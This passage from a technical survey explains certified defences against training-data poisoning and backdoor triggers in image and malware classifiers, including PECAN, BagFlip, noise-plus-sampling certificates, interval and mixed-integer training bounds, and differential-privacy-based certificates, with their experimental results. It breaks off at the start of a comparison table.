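The number of networks still limits PECAN to certifying against very low poisoning rates. With 100 parts on CIFAR-10, it can certify against at most 25 replaced images, or 0.05% of the training set. With 400 parts on EMBER, the maximum is 100 replaced programs, or 0.017%.

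Whether PECAN outperforms BagFlip on MNIST depends on which networks BagFlip uses. When both methods used fully connected networks, PECAN with 3,000 parts had higher certified accuracy at every poisoning rate. When BagFlip used the convolutional networks from its original paper, PECAN had higher certified accuracy only up to 0.63% poisoned data, or 378 images. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip still certified some predictions and PECAN certified none. However, PECAN's certificates cover a wider range of attacks, because they also hold when the attacker inserts or deletes examples.

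PECAN took 5.0 hours to train 600 MNIST networks on one graphics processor and 10.5 hours to train 3,000. Training either 50 or 100 networks on CIFAR-10 took 0.6 hours. Once the votes and abstentions are known, computing the radius takes almost no time, while BagFlip needed eight hours to prepare a lookup table for MNIST.

The team also tested faint triggers spread over the whole image, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Their convolutional networks achieved certified accuracy similar to that for one changed pixel.

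Larger networks need slower verifiers. Certifying one TinyImageNet image for 100 ResNet networks with a more precise verifier took 42 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 test images would take about 290 days.

### Tests against backdoor attacks

Zhang and colleagues also poisoned training sets and measured how the defences classified triggered inputs. They added BadNets patches to 0.2% of the images in CIFAR10-02 and MNIST, without changing the labels. The patches measured 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR10-02 and 4 × 4 on MNIST, where they used nine patches at different positions. On EMBER, they poisoned 0.1% of the programs with a trigger that changed three features.

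The table compares PECAN with Friendly Noise, an empirical defence that adds noise to the training data, and with Feature Partition Aggregation, a certified defence that trains each network on a different subset of the features. For the three certified defences, only certified answers count as correct or wrong, and all others count as abstentions.

| Defence | CIFAR10-02, wrong | CIFAR10-02, correct | MNIST, wrong | MNIST, correct | EMBER, wrong | EMBER, correct |
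|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 4.5% | 84.9% | 15.1% | 67.2% | 32.8% |
| Friendly Noise | 16.7% | 83.3% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 6.2% | 24.6% | 0.5% | 80.9% | 33.9% | 41.9% |
| Feature Partition Aggregation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 34.3% |
| PECAN | 0.9% | 22.9% | 0.5% | 80.9% | 2.2% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR10-02, PECAN abstained on about three-quarters of the triggered images. About 4% of its certified answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Deep Partition Aggregation. Friendly Noise let more attacks succeed but classified far more images correctly, because it never abstains.

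The BadNets tests used PatchGuard++, a verifier for patches whose threshold balances errors against abstentions. The team chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between accuracy and attack success, which a real defender could not do without knowing the attack. On MNIST, the chosen threshold made PECAN identical to Deep Partition Aggregation, so that result measures only the effect of the vote.

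The benefit of checking for triggers is clearer in the EMBER test. PECAN gave a wrong certified answer for 2.2% of the triggered malware, compared with 33.9% for the vote alone. The verifier without the vote was wrong for 6.6%, since it doesn't protect against poisoned training data.

PECAN's drawback is that it often abstains. A certificate against 600 replaced programs has to cover 1,200 changes, because each replacement counts as a deletion and an insertion. At least 2,700 of the 3,000 networks must therefore vote for the same class and be provably immune to the trigger, even though each trains on only about 200 programs. PECAN abstained on 68% of the triggered malware. On clean programs, it abstained on 56% and classified 42% correctly, while the undefended model classified 98% correctly.

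When the team did not let PECAN abstain, it misclassified 25.5% of the triggered malware. The best filter, Isolation Forest, misclassified 28.7%, with a standard error of 8.7 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Isolation Forest was more accurate on clean programs, at 94% compared with 89% for PECAN. Most of PECAN's advantage on triggered malware therefore came from abstaining.

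The filters removed few of the 600 poisoned programs. Isolation Forest discarded 73,961 programs, 146 of them poisoned. The spectral signatures method discarded 5,000, 134 of them poisoned.

Feature Partition Aggregation did better than PECAN on EMBER because a fixed trigger in three features can affect at most three of the method's networks. When the attacker used three different triggers, Feature Partition Aggregation's share of correct certified answers fell to 13%, compared with 37% for PECAN. On the image datasets, each of its networks saw only 4 or 14 pixels, and the defence abstained every time. It also does not cover false labels or inserted examples.

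An attacker who cannot force a wrong answer may still be able to make PECAN abstain. Zhang and colleagues suggest passing the inputs on which it abstains to a person or a fallback system. PECAN abstained on more than half of the clean EMBER programs, so at that rate most inputs would need this review even without an attack.

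## Certifying a neural network by random subsampling combined with noise

A defender can combine the noise used in RAB with the data subsets used in partition voting by training each network on a small random sample of the data and adding noise to that sample. Most samples then contain few poisoned images, so the noise has to mask much less poisoning.

### Sampling without noise

In bagging, the defender trains N networks, each on k training examples drawn at random, and the networks vote on each test image. The defender usually samples with replacement, so the same image can appear more than once in a sample. Jia, Cao and Gong derived a certificate for bagging in 2021, and Rose and Oprea derive it as a special case of their own certificate.

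Suppose the attacker replaces m of the n training examples. A sample misses all of them with probability (1 − m/n)^k, and a network trained on such a sample is the same as it would have been without the attack. Votes can change only in the remaining share of samples,

q = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

At worst, all of these votes move from the top class to the runner-up. The top class then loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the prediction is safe if

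p_A − p_B > 2q,

where p_A and p_B are the same confidence bounds on the vote probabilities as in RAB.

The margin p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, so q must be below one half. With samples of 100 images, this limits the certificate to 0.69% poisoned data, or 414 images in the full MNIST training set. If 1% of the data is poisoned, q is 0.63 and the required margin is 1.27, so certification is impossible.

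Voting over 600 separate parts of 100 images each could certify against at most 299 replaced images, even if each replacement changed only one part. Bagging has a higher limit because the attacker can't choose which samples the poisoned images enter, and several often land in the same sample. But the defender has to train thousands of networks and accept a small probability that the certificate is wrong.

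The limit on poisoned data is roughly 0.69/k, where k is the number of images in each sample, so smaller samples allow more poisoned data. The limit is 2.3% for samples of 30 images and 0.07% for samples of 1,000. Networks trained on smaller samples are less accurate, as they are when the training data is split into smaller separate parts.

As noted earlier, this certificate covers false labels but not a trigger on the test image.

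### BagFlip's random flips

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) adds noise to bagging so that the certificate also covers the trigger. It works on features with a fixed set of possible values, such as pixels that are either black or white. After drawing a sample, the defender keeps each feature with probability ρ and otherwise changes it to one of the other values at random. The defender does the same to the labels and to the test image.

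If ρ is 0.8 and the attacker has turned one black pixel white, the network receives a white pixel 80% of the time, compared with 20% without the attack. A poisoned image in the sample therefore has a limited effect on the vote, whereas the bagging certificate must be computed as if that image decided the vote.

Under the L0 budget, the attacker may change up to s values in each of r training examples, counting the label as one value, and up to s features of the test input. An attack that adds one bright pixel and a false label to a training example needs s = 2, which also allows a two-pixel trigger at test time.

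The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the observed votes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with four possible outcomes, each consisting of a noisy sample and a noisy test image.

| Outcome | Probability without the attack | Probability with the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |

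Suppose the smoothed classifier returns "7" with probability 95% without the attack. In the worst case, it returns "7" on the outcomes that become rarer under attack. Outcome 1 contributes 40 of the 95 percentage points but only 10 under attack. Outcomes 2 and 3 contribute 50 in both cases. Outcome 4 contributes the last 5 points, which grow to 20 under attack. The probability of "7" under attack is therefore at least 10 + 50 + 20 = 80%, so "7" keeps its majority.

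A real training set has far too many outcomes to list, so Zhang and colleagues group those with the same ratio. The ratio depends only on how many values match the clean data and how many match the poisoned data. With black and white pixels and ρ = 0.8, each pixel that matches only the poisoned version makes the outcome four times as likely under attack. The defender can therefore group outcomes by the number of poisoned examples in the sample and the difference between the number of mismatches with the clean data and with the poisoned data.

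The number of steps needed to compute the certificates grows as d³ + k²d², where d is the number of features and k is the number of training examples in each sample. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and samples of 100, that is about 6.6 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. The defender also has to use exact fractions, because some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. All of this can be done in advance for every possible vote probability, so that the defender can then look up each certificate.

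Rose and Oprea found a formula that gives the same certificates in about k²s² steps, as long as s is much smaller than d. It avoids most of the computation because a pixel the attacker doesn't change has the same distribution with and without the attack. For one changed pixel and samples of 100, the number of steps falls to about 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip equalled or beat earlier certified defences when the poisoning used no trigger, and beat them against backdoor attacks. In their later comparison with PECAN, described in the previous section, BagFlip did less well on data that tolerates little noise.

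### Measuring the difference with an f-divergence

Rose and Oprea wanted certificates for limits on the L1, L2 or L-infinity size of a change, using Gaussian and other continuous noise. They used f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. For each outcome, divide its probability under one distribution by its probability under the other. If the distributions are identical, every ratio is 1. An f-divergence applies a function f to the ratios and averages the results:

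D_f(P‖Q) = average of f(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from Q.

The function f must be convex and satisfy f(1) = 0, so that identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Different choices of f give different divergences.

The simplest f-divergence for this purpose is the total-variation distance, with f(u) = |u − 1|/2. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. So an attack can't change the probability that the network returns 7, for example, by more than this distance. A vote margin of more than twice the distance therefore proves that the prediction is safe. In bagging, the distance is at most q, which gives the rule p_A − p_B > 2q.

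In the example with four outcomes, the distance is 0.3, so the probability of "7" cannot fall below 65%. The ratios themselves gave a better bound of 80%. Total variation is easy to compute, but it discards information about the individual ratios. Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020) how to turn limits on one or more divergences into a certificate for a smoothed classifier.

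Computing the divergence directly would be difficult, because there are n^k ways to draw k examples from n. Rose and Oprea simplify the problem in three steps:

1. For each possible sample, compare the noisy clean version with the noisy poisoned version and find an upper limit on the divergence between them.
2. Group the samples by s, the number of poisoned examples they contain. With Gaussian noise and a limit of ε_f on the L2 change to each image, the combined change to a sample is at most ε_f√s, so every sample in the group has the same limit.
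3. Multiply each group's limit by the probability of drawing a sample from that group, and add the results.

The third step is valid because an f-divergence between two averages is never larger than the average of the separate divergences. The result is

τ = Σ Binom(s; k, m/n) · δ(ε_f√s/σ),

where the sum runs from s = 0 to k, Binom is the binomial probability of drawing s poisoned examples, and δ gives the divergence for Gaussian noise. For total variation, δ(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1. To include a trigger of L2 size ε_te on the test image, replace ε_f√s with √(sε_f² + ε_te²).

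The sum can be larger than the true divergence because it allows for a classifier that can identify which training examples are in its sample, although an ordinary network receives only the noisy images. BagFlip's certificate also allows for this, so both methods may understate how much poisoning the vote can withstand. For bagging without noise, the calculation is exact if all the clean and poisoned examples are distinct.

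### An example with 1% poisoned data

The table is for samples of 100 images, with 1% of the training set poisoned and each poisoned image changed by an L2 distance of σ. A sample contains one poisoned image on average. Each row gives the total-variation distance for a given number of poisoned images in the sample, except the last, which gives the average of these distances, each weighted by the share of samples with that number.

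| Poisoned images in the sample | Share of samples | Distance without a trigger | Distance with a trigger of size σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | about 0.69 | about 0.75 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Without noise, the distance would be 1 for every sample that contains a poisoned image, and the total would be 0.63, as in the earlier bagging result. No vote margin would be large enough. Gaussian noise reduces the total to 0.29, so the margin only has to exceed 0.58. In a two-class vote, 80% against 20% would be enough.

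The trigger raises the total variation distance to 0.501 because it affects even the samples that contain no poisoned images. The required margin is now just over 1, so total variation alone cannot certify anything.

Other f-divergences can. For a number β of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest value, over all events, of

(probability with the attack) − β · (probability without it).

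With β = 1, this divergence is total variation. With β = 3, it is about 0.25 in the trigger example. If a two-class vote is wrong with probability 8% before the attack, it is wrong with probability at most 3 × 8% + 25% = 49% afterwards, which is below 50%, so the prediction is safe. The best β, about 2.5, raises the limit on the probability of a wrong vote before the attack to about 8.5%.

A defender can therefore certify this example with the trigger if at least 92% of the votes agree, after allowing for uncertainty in the count. Without the trigger, no other β improves on total variation in a two-class vote. Rose and Oprea use the whole family of hockey-stick divergences. If the defender knows the exact values of these divergences, no other method can prove more from the vote probabilities alone.

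On the full MNIST training set, 1% is 600 images, whereas RAB with 10,000 networks can cover at most 10 images changed by σ.

### Experiments on full training sets

Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB under an attacker who changes training images and adds a trigger but leaves the labels correct. They trained every network from random weights and gave the attacker the same L2 limit for each training image and for the trigger.

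| Dataset | Networks | Images per sample | Noise levels σ | L2 limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 300 | 0.75 and 1.0 | 1 |
| MNIST-17 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.75 and 1.0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR10-02 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.35 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

An L2 limit of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. This makes the MNIST budget far more realistic than the triggers of size 0.1 that Weber and colleagues used in RAB's main experiments.

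On MNIST-17, RAB had only trivial certified accuracy when more than 0.5% of the training data, or about 65 images, was poisoned. The new method still had over 45% certified accuracy with 2% poisoned, or about 260 images. Rose and Oprea attribute the improvement to sampling. At the 2% rate, a sample of 100 contains two poisoned images on average, while every RAB network trains on all 260.

RAB could not have certified any predictions at these poisoning rates with the noise levels used. Even if all 10,000 networks agree, its certified radius at σ = 1 is about 3 after correcting for testing 2,163 images. This covers a change of size 1 to each of seven training images and to the test image. Covering 65 training images would require σ to be at least 2.7. Rose and Oprea ran RAB only at the noise levels chosen for their own method, so the experiment does not show how accurate RAB would be at σ =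 2.7. They argue that so much noise would destroy its accuracy, which is likely for photographs but less certain for telling a 1 from a 7.

However, a classifier that always returned the same digit would have a certified accuracy of about 50% on this two-class set. The result shows that certificates can extend much further than RAB's, but a defender who expected 2% poisoned data would still need a better method.

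Sampling also reduces the computation. Rose and Oprea trained each sampled MNIST network for 200 passes through 300 images, so the 10,000 networks processed 600 million images in total, compared with 12 billion for RAB's networks.

### When noise stops helping

Sampling removes most of the poisoned images, and noise weakens the rest. The noise also makes the clean images harder to learn, so it helps only if it weakens the attack more than it weakens the vote. Without an attack, plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with noise.

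Which effect is larger depends on the size of the attacker's changes. In the MNIST experiments described earlier, which used no trigger, noise helped at an L2 limit of 1 but hardly at 2. The noise had σ = 0.5, so these limits are two and four standard deviations. For a sample with one poisoned image, the total-variation distance is 0.68 at a limit of 1 and 0.95 at a limit of 2. The guarantee for bagging without noise uses a distance of 1, and 0.95 is only a slight improvement on that.

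The defender could raise σ to match the larger change, but with enough noise the networks can't recognise the images. Rose and Oprea recommend plain bagging in that case. Its certificate doesn't depend on the size of the change, so it stays the same even if the attacker replaces whole images.

The best type of noise also depends on the budget. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, was competitive only for L1 limits at high poisoning rates. In that setting, it did slightly better than Gaussian noise once at least 1.5% of the data was poisoned.

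Reducing the sample size k has a similar effect to increasing the noise level σ, since a smaller sample contains fewer poisoned images but gives the network less to learn from. Rose and Oprea write that they do not yet understand this trade-off well. A defender therefore has to try several combinations of k and σ and compare their certified accuracy at the poisoning budget the defender cares about.

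### Noise on the labels

Adding noise only to the images does not help against a dirty-label attack. If a sample contains a 7 that the attacker has relabelled as a 1, the false label shows that the data has changed, however noisy the image is. The total-variation distance for that sample is 1, as in plain bagging. To do better, the defender has to randomize the labels too.

Rose and Oprea tested bagging with label noise, keeping each label with probability 0.9 and otherwise replacing it with a different label chosen at random. The attacker could change the training images and labels but not the test image. Adding label noise improved on plain bagging only for the two-class datasets, MNIST-17 and CIFAR10-02.

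They explain that a network can still recognise an image when every pixel is noisy because the image has hundreds of pixels, whereas the label is a single value and the only information about the correct answer. For MNIST, they used samples of 30 images, about three per class, and label noise makes about three of the labels in each sample wrong.

The same noise also hides a false label less well with ten classes than with two, because the observed label is much stronger evidence of the label before the noise. With two classes, a given label appears 90% of the time if it was the label before the noise and 10% of the time if it was not, a ratio of 9. With ten classes, the 10% is split among the nine other labels, so each appears about 1.1% of the time and the ratio is 81.

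On MNIST-17, adding strong noise to both images and labels produced certificates against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training data, or about 455 images. Plain bagging with the same sample size of 30 images cannot certify against more than 2.3%, even if all the networks agree.

These experiments cover false labels without a trigger, and the comparison with RAB covers a trigger without false labels. Neither covers the original attack by Gu and colleagues, which used both. The formulas allow a certificate against both together, but the defender would have to add noise to the training images, the labels and the test image, and each addition lowers accuracy.

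### Adding noise only to the test image

A defender can protect against both false labels and a trigger without adding noise to the training data. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) analysed a method that trains one network on each of N separate parts of the training data, then picks a network at random and gives it a noisy copy of the test image. The smoothed prediction is the answer this procedure returns most often.

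Let r be the number of parts that the attacker changes, and let τ_te be the total-variation distance between noisy copies of the test image with and without the trigger. The total distance is then at most

r/N + (1 − r/N) · τ_te.

A changed part counts as completely lost, and an unchanged part is affected only by the trigger. With 1,000 parts, 100 of them changed, and a trigger of size σ, the distance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.44. The vote then needs a margin of about 0.89, though other hockey-stick divergences may again allow a smaller margin.

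This guarantee covers any change to the affected training examples, including false labels, insertions and deletions. It is similar to PECAN's, but the method handles the trigger with noise instead of a verifier, so the defender does not have to analyse each network's internals. However, the networks have to classify noisy images correctly, and they may be bad at this if they were trained only on clean ones.

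The defender can train the N networks once and use them for any number of predictions. This avoids the limit on predictions that Zhang and colleagues criticise in randomized defences.

But that limit can be high. If 10,000 networks all agree, and the defender divides a permitted error of 0.001 among ten classes and 10,000 MNIST images, the lower bound on the top class's probability is 99.82%. Planning for a million images instead would lower the bound only to 99.77%. Retraining is therefore a smaller burden than the first round of training, if the defender sets the number of predictions in advance.

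## Certifying a single training run without an ensemble

The neural network certificates described so far depend on the votes of many models. A defender who wants to train and deploy one network needs a proof that accounts for how corrupted data affects training at each step. Researchers have done this approximately for networks and exactly for very small linear models. They have also derived certificates from differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence training, but these certificates still require many training runs.

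### Keeping an interval around every parameter

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how the error would change if each parameter increased slightly. It averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, replace each parameter with an interval that contains every value it could have reached under any attack within the budget. They update the intervals in four steps for each batch:

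1. Carry ranges forward through the network for each example, as PECAN's verifier does, but with ranges for the weights as well as the inputs.
2. Carry ranges backward to find the lowest and highest possible gradient for each example.
3. Find the lowest and highest possible average gradient if the attacker has corrupted up to n examples in the batch.
4. Subtract the highest average, times the learning rate, from the lower end of each interval, and the lowest average from the upper end in the same way.

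The third step depends on the budget. If each corrupted example may change only by a limited amount, the defender calculates how much corruption could raise each example's gradient and adds the n largest increases. If the attacker may replace examples with arbitrary ones, a single gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the defender has to clip every gradient value to between −κ and κ during training. The n replaced examples then add at most nκ to the sum.

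In an example with invented numbers, a model has one parameter, θ, and gives an input x the score θx. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if negative. There are ten training examples, all with x = 1 and label +1, and every step uses all ten. The error is ½(θx − y)², where y is the label, so the gradient for each clean example is θ − 1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and the defender clips gradients to between −1 and 1. The attacker may replace one example.

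In the first step, the nine untouched examples each have a gradient of −1, and the replacement has a gradient between −1 and 1. Their average is between −1 and −0.8, so θ moves to between 0.4 and 0.5.

In the second step, the clean gradients are also uncertain because θ is. Each is between −0.6 and −0.5, so the nine add up to between −5.4 and −4.5. With the replacement, the average is between −0.64 and −0.35. The new interval for θ runs from 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.575 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82. Training without an attack would give θ = 0.75. A test input of x = 1 has a positive score for every θ in the interval, so the prediction "+1" is certified.

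The interval is wider than necessary because its lower end combines a starting value of 0.4 with clean gradients that occur only at 0.5. No replacement could move θ outside the range from 0.62 to 0.75. The excess width grows because each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.45 and adds 0.1. After seven steps, the interval runs from −0.40 to 2.37 and the certificate is lost, although the worst replacement would leave θ at about 0.88.

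In a network, the method is also loose because it picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker must corrupt the same examples for all of them. It also allows for n corrupted examples in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data. Their bounds were weaker for tasks with many classes than for two-class tasks or regression, where the model predicts a number.

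The certificate applies to one training run. It assumes that the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the training settings are the same with and without the attack. The attacker may know all of them. If the attacker doesn't know the order, the defender can use a probabilistic guarantee instead. For instance, with 600 poisoned images among 60,000 and random batches of 6,000, a batch contains 60 poisoned images on average and is very unlikely to contain more than 100. The deterministic certificate has to allow for all 600 in one batch.

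When an attacker inserts images, as Gu and colleagues did, the training sets with and without those images differ in order as well as content. The defender can avoid the difference in order by comparing the received batches with the same batches after removing up to n images. Sosnin and colleagues give a bound for removals that requires no clipping, and on a toy dataset it was tighter than their bounds for other kinds of change.

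### Results for interval bounds

The interval calculation usually added less than twice the running time of ordinary training. The table lists the four main tests against poisoning.

| Dataset | Parameters that the defender trained | Batch size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use, about 2 million records | Small fully connected networks | Up to 10,000 | 1 |
| MNIST | A linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
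| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | The dense layer of a small convolutional network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Udacity (driving videos) | The dense layers of a steering network | 10,000 | 2 |

In the electricity test, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicted power consumption. The team could prove a useful limit on its average squared error even when the attacker could change all 10,000 records in a batch, each by a limited amount. The guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks and stronger for larger batches, because a fixed number of poisoned records makes up a smaller share of a larger batch.

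The MNIST test covered only false labels. The defender first reduced each image to 32 features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. As with the shared features described earlier, this is safe only if the images are clean, so the certificate does not cover backdoors. The model trained for only three passes of one step each. Deep Partition Aggregation, which votes over separate parts of the data, gave stronger guarantees at every number of false labels tested. However, the team estimate that training its 3,000 networks takes about 20 hours. The interval method took a few seconds.

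The retinal test is closer to how a defender might use the method. The network had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units, and it classified scans as normal or abnormal. The team first trained it on data they assumed to be clean, leaving out scans with drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina. They then fine-tuned only the dense layer on batches in which half the scans showed drusen and might be poisoned. With about 500 poisoned scans in a batch of 6,000 and changes of more than 0.02 per pixel, the certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of the original network, so the defender could no longer prove that fine-tuning was better than keeping that network. When the attacker could change only labels, it took at least 600 false labels, or 20% of the drusen scans in the batch, to bring the certified accuracy below that level.

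The driving test used a network that predicts the steering angle from a camera image. The certified limit on its error also rose with the number of false training labels, and how fast it rose depended strongly on how far each label could be from the truth.

### Including the trigger

To certify against a backdoor, the defender also replaces each pixel of the test image with a range and carries both the image and parameter ranges through the network. If the correct class has the highest score for every combination of values in those ranges, the defender has the joint guarantee described earlier, which covers the poisoned training data and the trigger.

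Sosnin and colleagues tried this on the retinal scans, with the same limit per pixel for the training images and the trigger. Even with no poisoned data, a limit of 0.009 on the trigger brought certified accuracy below 50% on this two-class task, and poisoning lowered it further. Much of the loss therefore came from the trigger's direct effect on the test image, although the team had pretrained the network to resist small changes to its input.

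This limit covers a faint tint over the whole image. The bright pixel used by Gu and colleagues can change a pixel's value by 1, over 100 times the limit. Allowing that much change in every pixel would let the attacker replace the whole test image, so no useful certificate could be given. A defender would instead need a verifier that allows large changes to a small number of pixels, as in PECAN's tests.

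### Solving for the worst attack exactly

Bounding each parameter with a separate interval loses information about how the parameters depend on each other and on the attacker's earlier choices. A slower version of Abstract Gradient Training keeps this information by writing the whole training run as an optimisation problem. On a toy dataset of 128 points, with a ten-parameter model and one false label, the interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. The optimisation took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15. Sosnin and colleagues trained a model for every possible false label and confirmed that some attack could reach each end of each of these narrower intervals.

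Using separate intervals left a small gap, because together they also allow combinations of values that no single attack produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap by encoding the attack, the training and the test predictions in one mixed-integer program.

The problem has a variable s for each training example, equal to 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 if not. These variables add up to at most n. If a feature has the value 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1, its new value must be between 0.5 − 0.1s and 0.5 + 0.1s, so it stays at 0.5 when s = 0. Further equations compute the gradients and connect the parameters at each step with those at the step before. For a network with standard ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, every neuron also needs a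 0-or-1 variable for each example at each step. The objective is to maximise the number of test errors the final model makes.

A solver searches for the worst attack by splitting the problem into smaller cases. It tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack could do. It discards any case whose upper bound is no higher than the damage already found. When the overall upper bound equals the damage done by the worst attack found, the answer is exact. For the one-parameter example, an exact method would return the range 0.62 to 0.75 after two steps.

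Sosnin and colleagues describe this method as sound and complete. A method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. Interval bounds, like most certificates, are sound but incomplete. If a sound and complete method cannot issue a certificate, an attack exists, and the solver produces it. If the solver runs out of time, its upper bound is still a sound certificate, but the result is not complete.

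The experiments used a single linear layer, which amounts to a linear support vector machine for classification and ordinary linear regression for predicting numbers.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Input features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | 20 | 4 | Replace 8 examples |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 89 | 10 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
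| Half-moons (artificial points) | 100 | 40 | 9 | Change labels |

On the half-moons data, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when there were at most five false labels. Earlier incomplete methods certified nothing in any of these settings, partly because they need larger datasets.

An exact result for Iris or half-moons also differs from certified accuracy as defined in the other sections. It gives the accuracy when the attacker chooses the single poisoned training set that causes the most test errors. Certified accuracy counts an image only if no attack can change its prediction, even an attack designed for that image alone, so it can be lower even when both calculations are exact.

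Sosnin and colleagues explain that the problem could cover backdoors if the test inputs were also variables that the attacker can change, but none of the experiments included a trigger on the test input.

Problem size is the main obstacle. A network with just 50 ReLU neurons would need 3 million binary variables for one pass through MNIST. Certificates based on the neural tangent kernel (covered in the next section) treat the network as infinitely wide, so they don't have to follow each training step.

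### From privacy to robustness

Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a training set by making it hard to tell from a model whether any one record was there. A randomized training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any event E,

P(E after training on D) ≤ e^ε · P(E after training on D′) + δ.

The event could be that the trained model classifies a particular image as a 1. If ε and δ are small, one corrupted example cannot raise the probability of this event by much.

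Repeating the argument covers several examples. An attacker who changes k examples can be treated as changing them one at a time, which gives a chain of training sets, each differing from the last in one example. Applying the inequality k times gives

P(E after k changes) ≤ e^(kε) · P(E before) + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0, there are two classes, and a model trained on the received data gives the wrong answer with probability 10%. By the group-privacy argument, each changed example multiplies this probability by at most 1.105. After 16 changes it is at most 49.5%, so the correct answer is still more likely. After 17 it could be 54.7%. With δ = 0.00001, the limit after 16 changes rises by only 0.04 percentage points. With ε = 1 and the same 10% starting probability, the certificate covers only one change.

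With more classes, the top class's probability p_A may fall while the runner-up's probability p_B rises. If δ = 0, the prediction is safe when p_A > e^(2kε) · p_B.

The usual algorithm for training networks this way is DP-SGD. At each step, it draws a random batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Because the noise goes into the training steps instead of the images, the certificate does not depend on how much the attacker changes each example, and it also covers false labels.

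Rose and Oprea trace this approach through three papers. Ma and colleagues (2019) certified a model's overall accuracy, using the fact that differential privacy also limits changes in averages. For example, if a private algorithm with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 has an average error of 5%, changing ten training examples can raise that error to at most 13.6%. Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to individual predictions, using a more detailed group-privacy analysis of DP-SGD.

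The most recent of the three is *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) by Saxena and colleagues, whose method for adding noise to the test image appeared in the previous section. They write that the 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues does not account for how the effects of changed examples add up. Ten changed examples in the same batch can move the sum of the gradients ten times as far as one can. If they are right, the certified budgets from the 2023 analysis are too large.

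### A tighter certificate for private training

A single pair of values for ε and δ describes an algorithm only roughly. Saxena and colleagues use its privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. These values are the hockey-stick divergences from the previous section, with β = e^ε. For an attack budget with profile δ(ε), the prediction is safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

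The first term is the lowest probability the top class could have under attack, and the second is the lowest probability that the answer is not the runner-up. The condition has the same form as RAB's Theorem 1, and the two limits come from differential privacy.

For DP-SGD, the profile depends on how many poisoned examples enter each batch. The defender computes a separate profile for each of the R + 1 ways to divide R changes into additions and deletions. This gives a larger certificate than a single profile covering all the cases.

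When the noise is large compared with the share of examples sampled in each step, there is a useful approximation. Let γ be that share, σ the noise relative to the gradient limit, and T the number of steps. In a two-class task, the certificate covers about

σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) / (γ√T)

additions and deletions. With σ = 5, γ = 1%, 800 steps (eight passes through the data) and p_A = 90%, that is 22. Four times as many passes would halve it if p_A stayed the same. Saxena and colleagues also found that certified accuracy fell as the number of passes grew.

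To cover a backdoor, the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test image and combines the two profiles numerically. Saxena and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could add or delete training examples and place a trigger of limited L2 size on the test image. In another MNIST experiment, the attacker could make only limited changes to the training images, and the defender added noise to those images too. For attacks without a trigger, their certificates for DP-SGD improved on those from Liu and colleagues' approach.

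These certificates cover the most likely answer across many random training runs. To estimate that answer's probability, the defender has to train many private networks and count their answers, as in RAB. One private network could give a different answer by chance, even without an attack. The approach therefore certifies an ordinary private training algorithm but not a single network it produces.

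### Comparing the three approaches

| | Interval bounds | Mixed-integer programming | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
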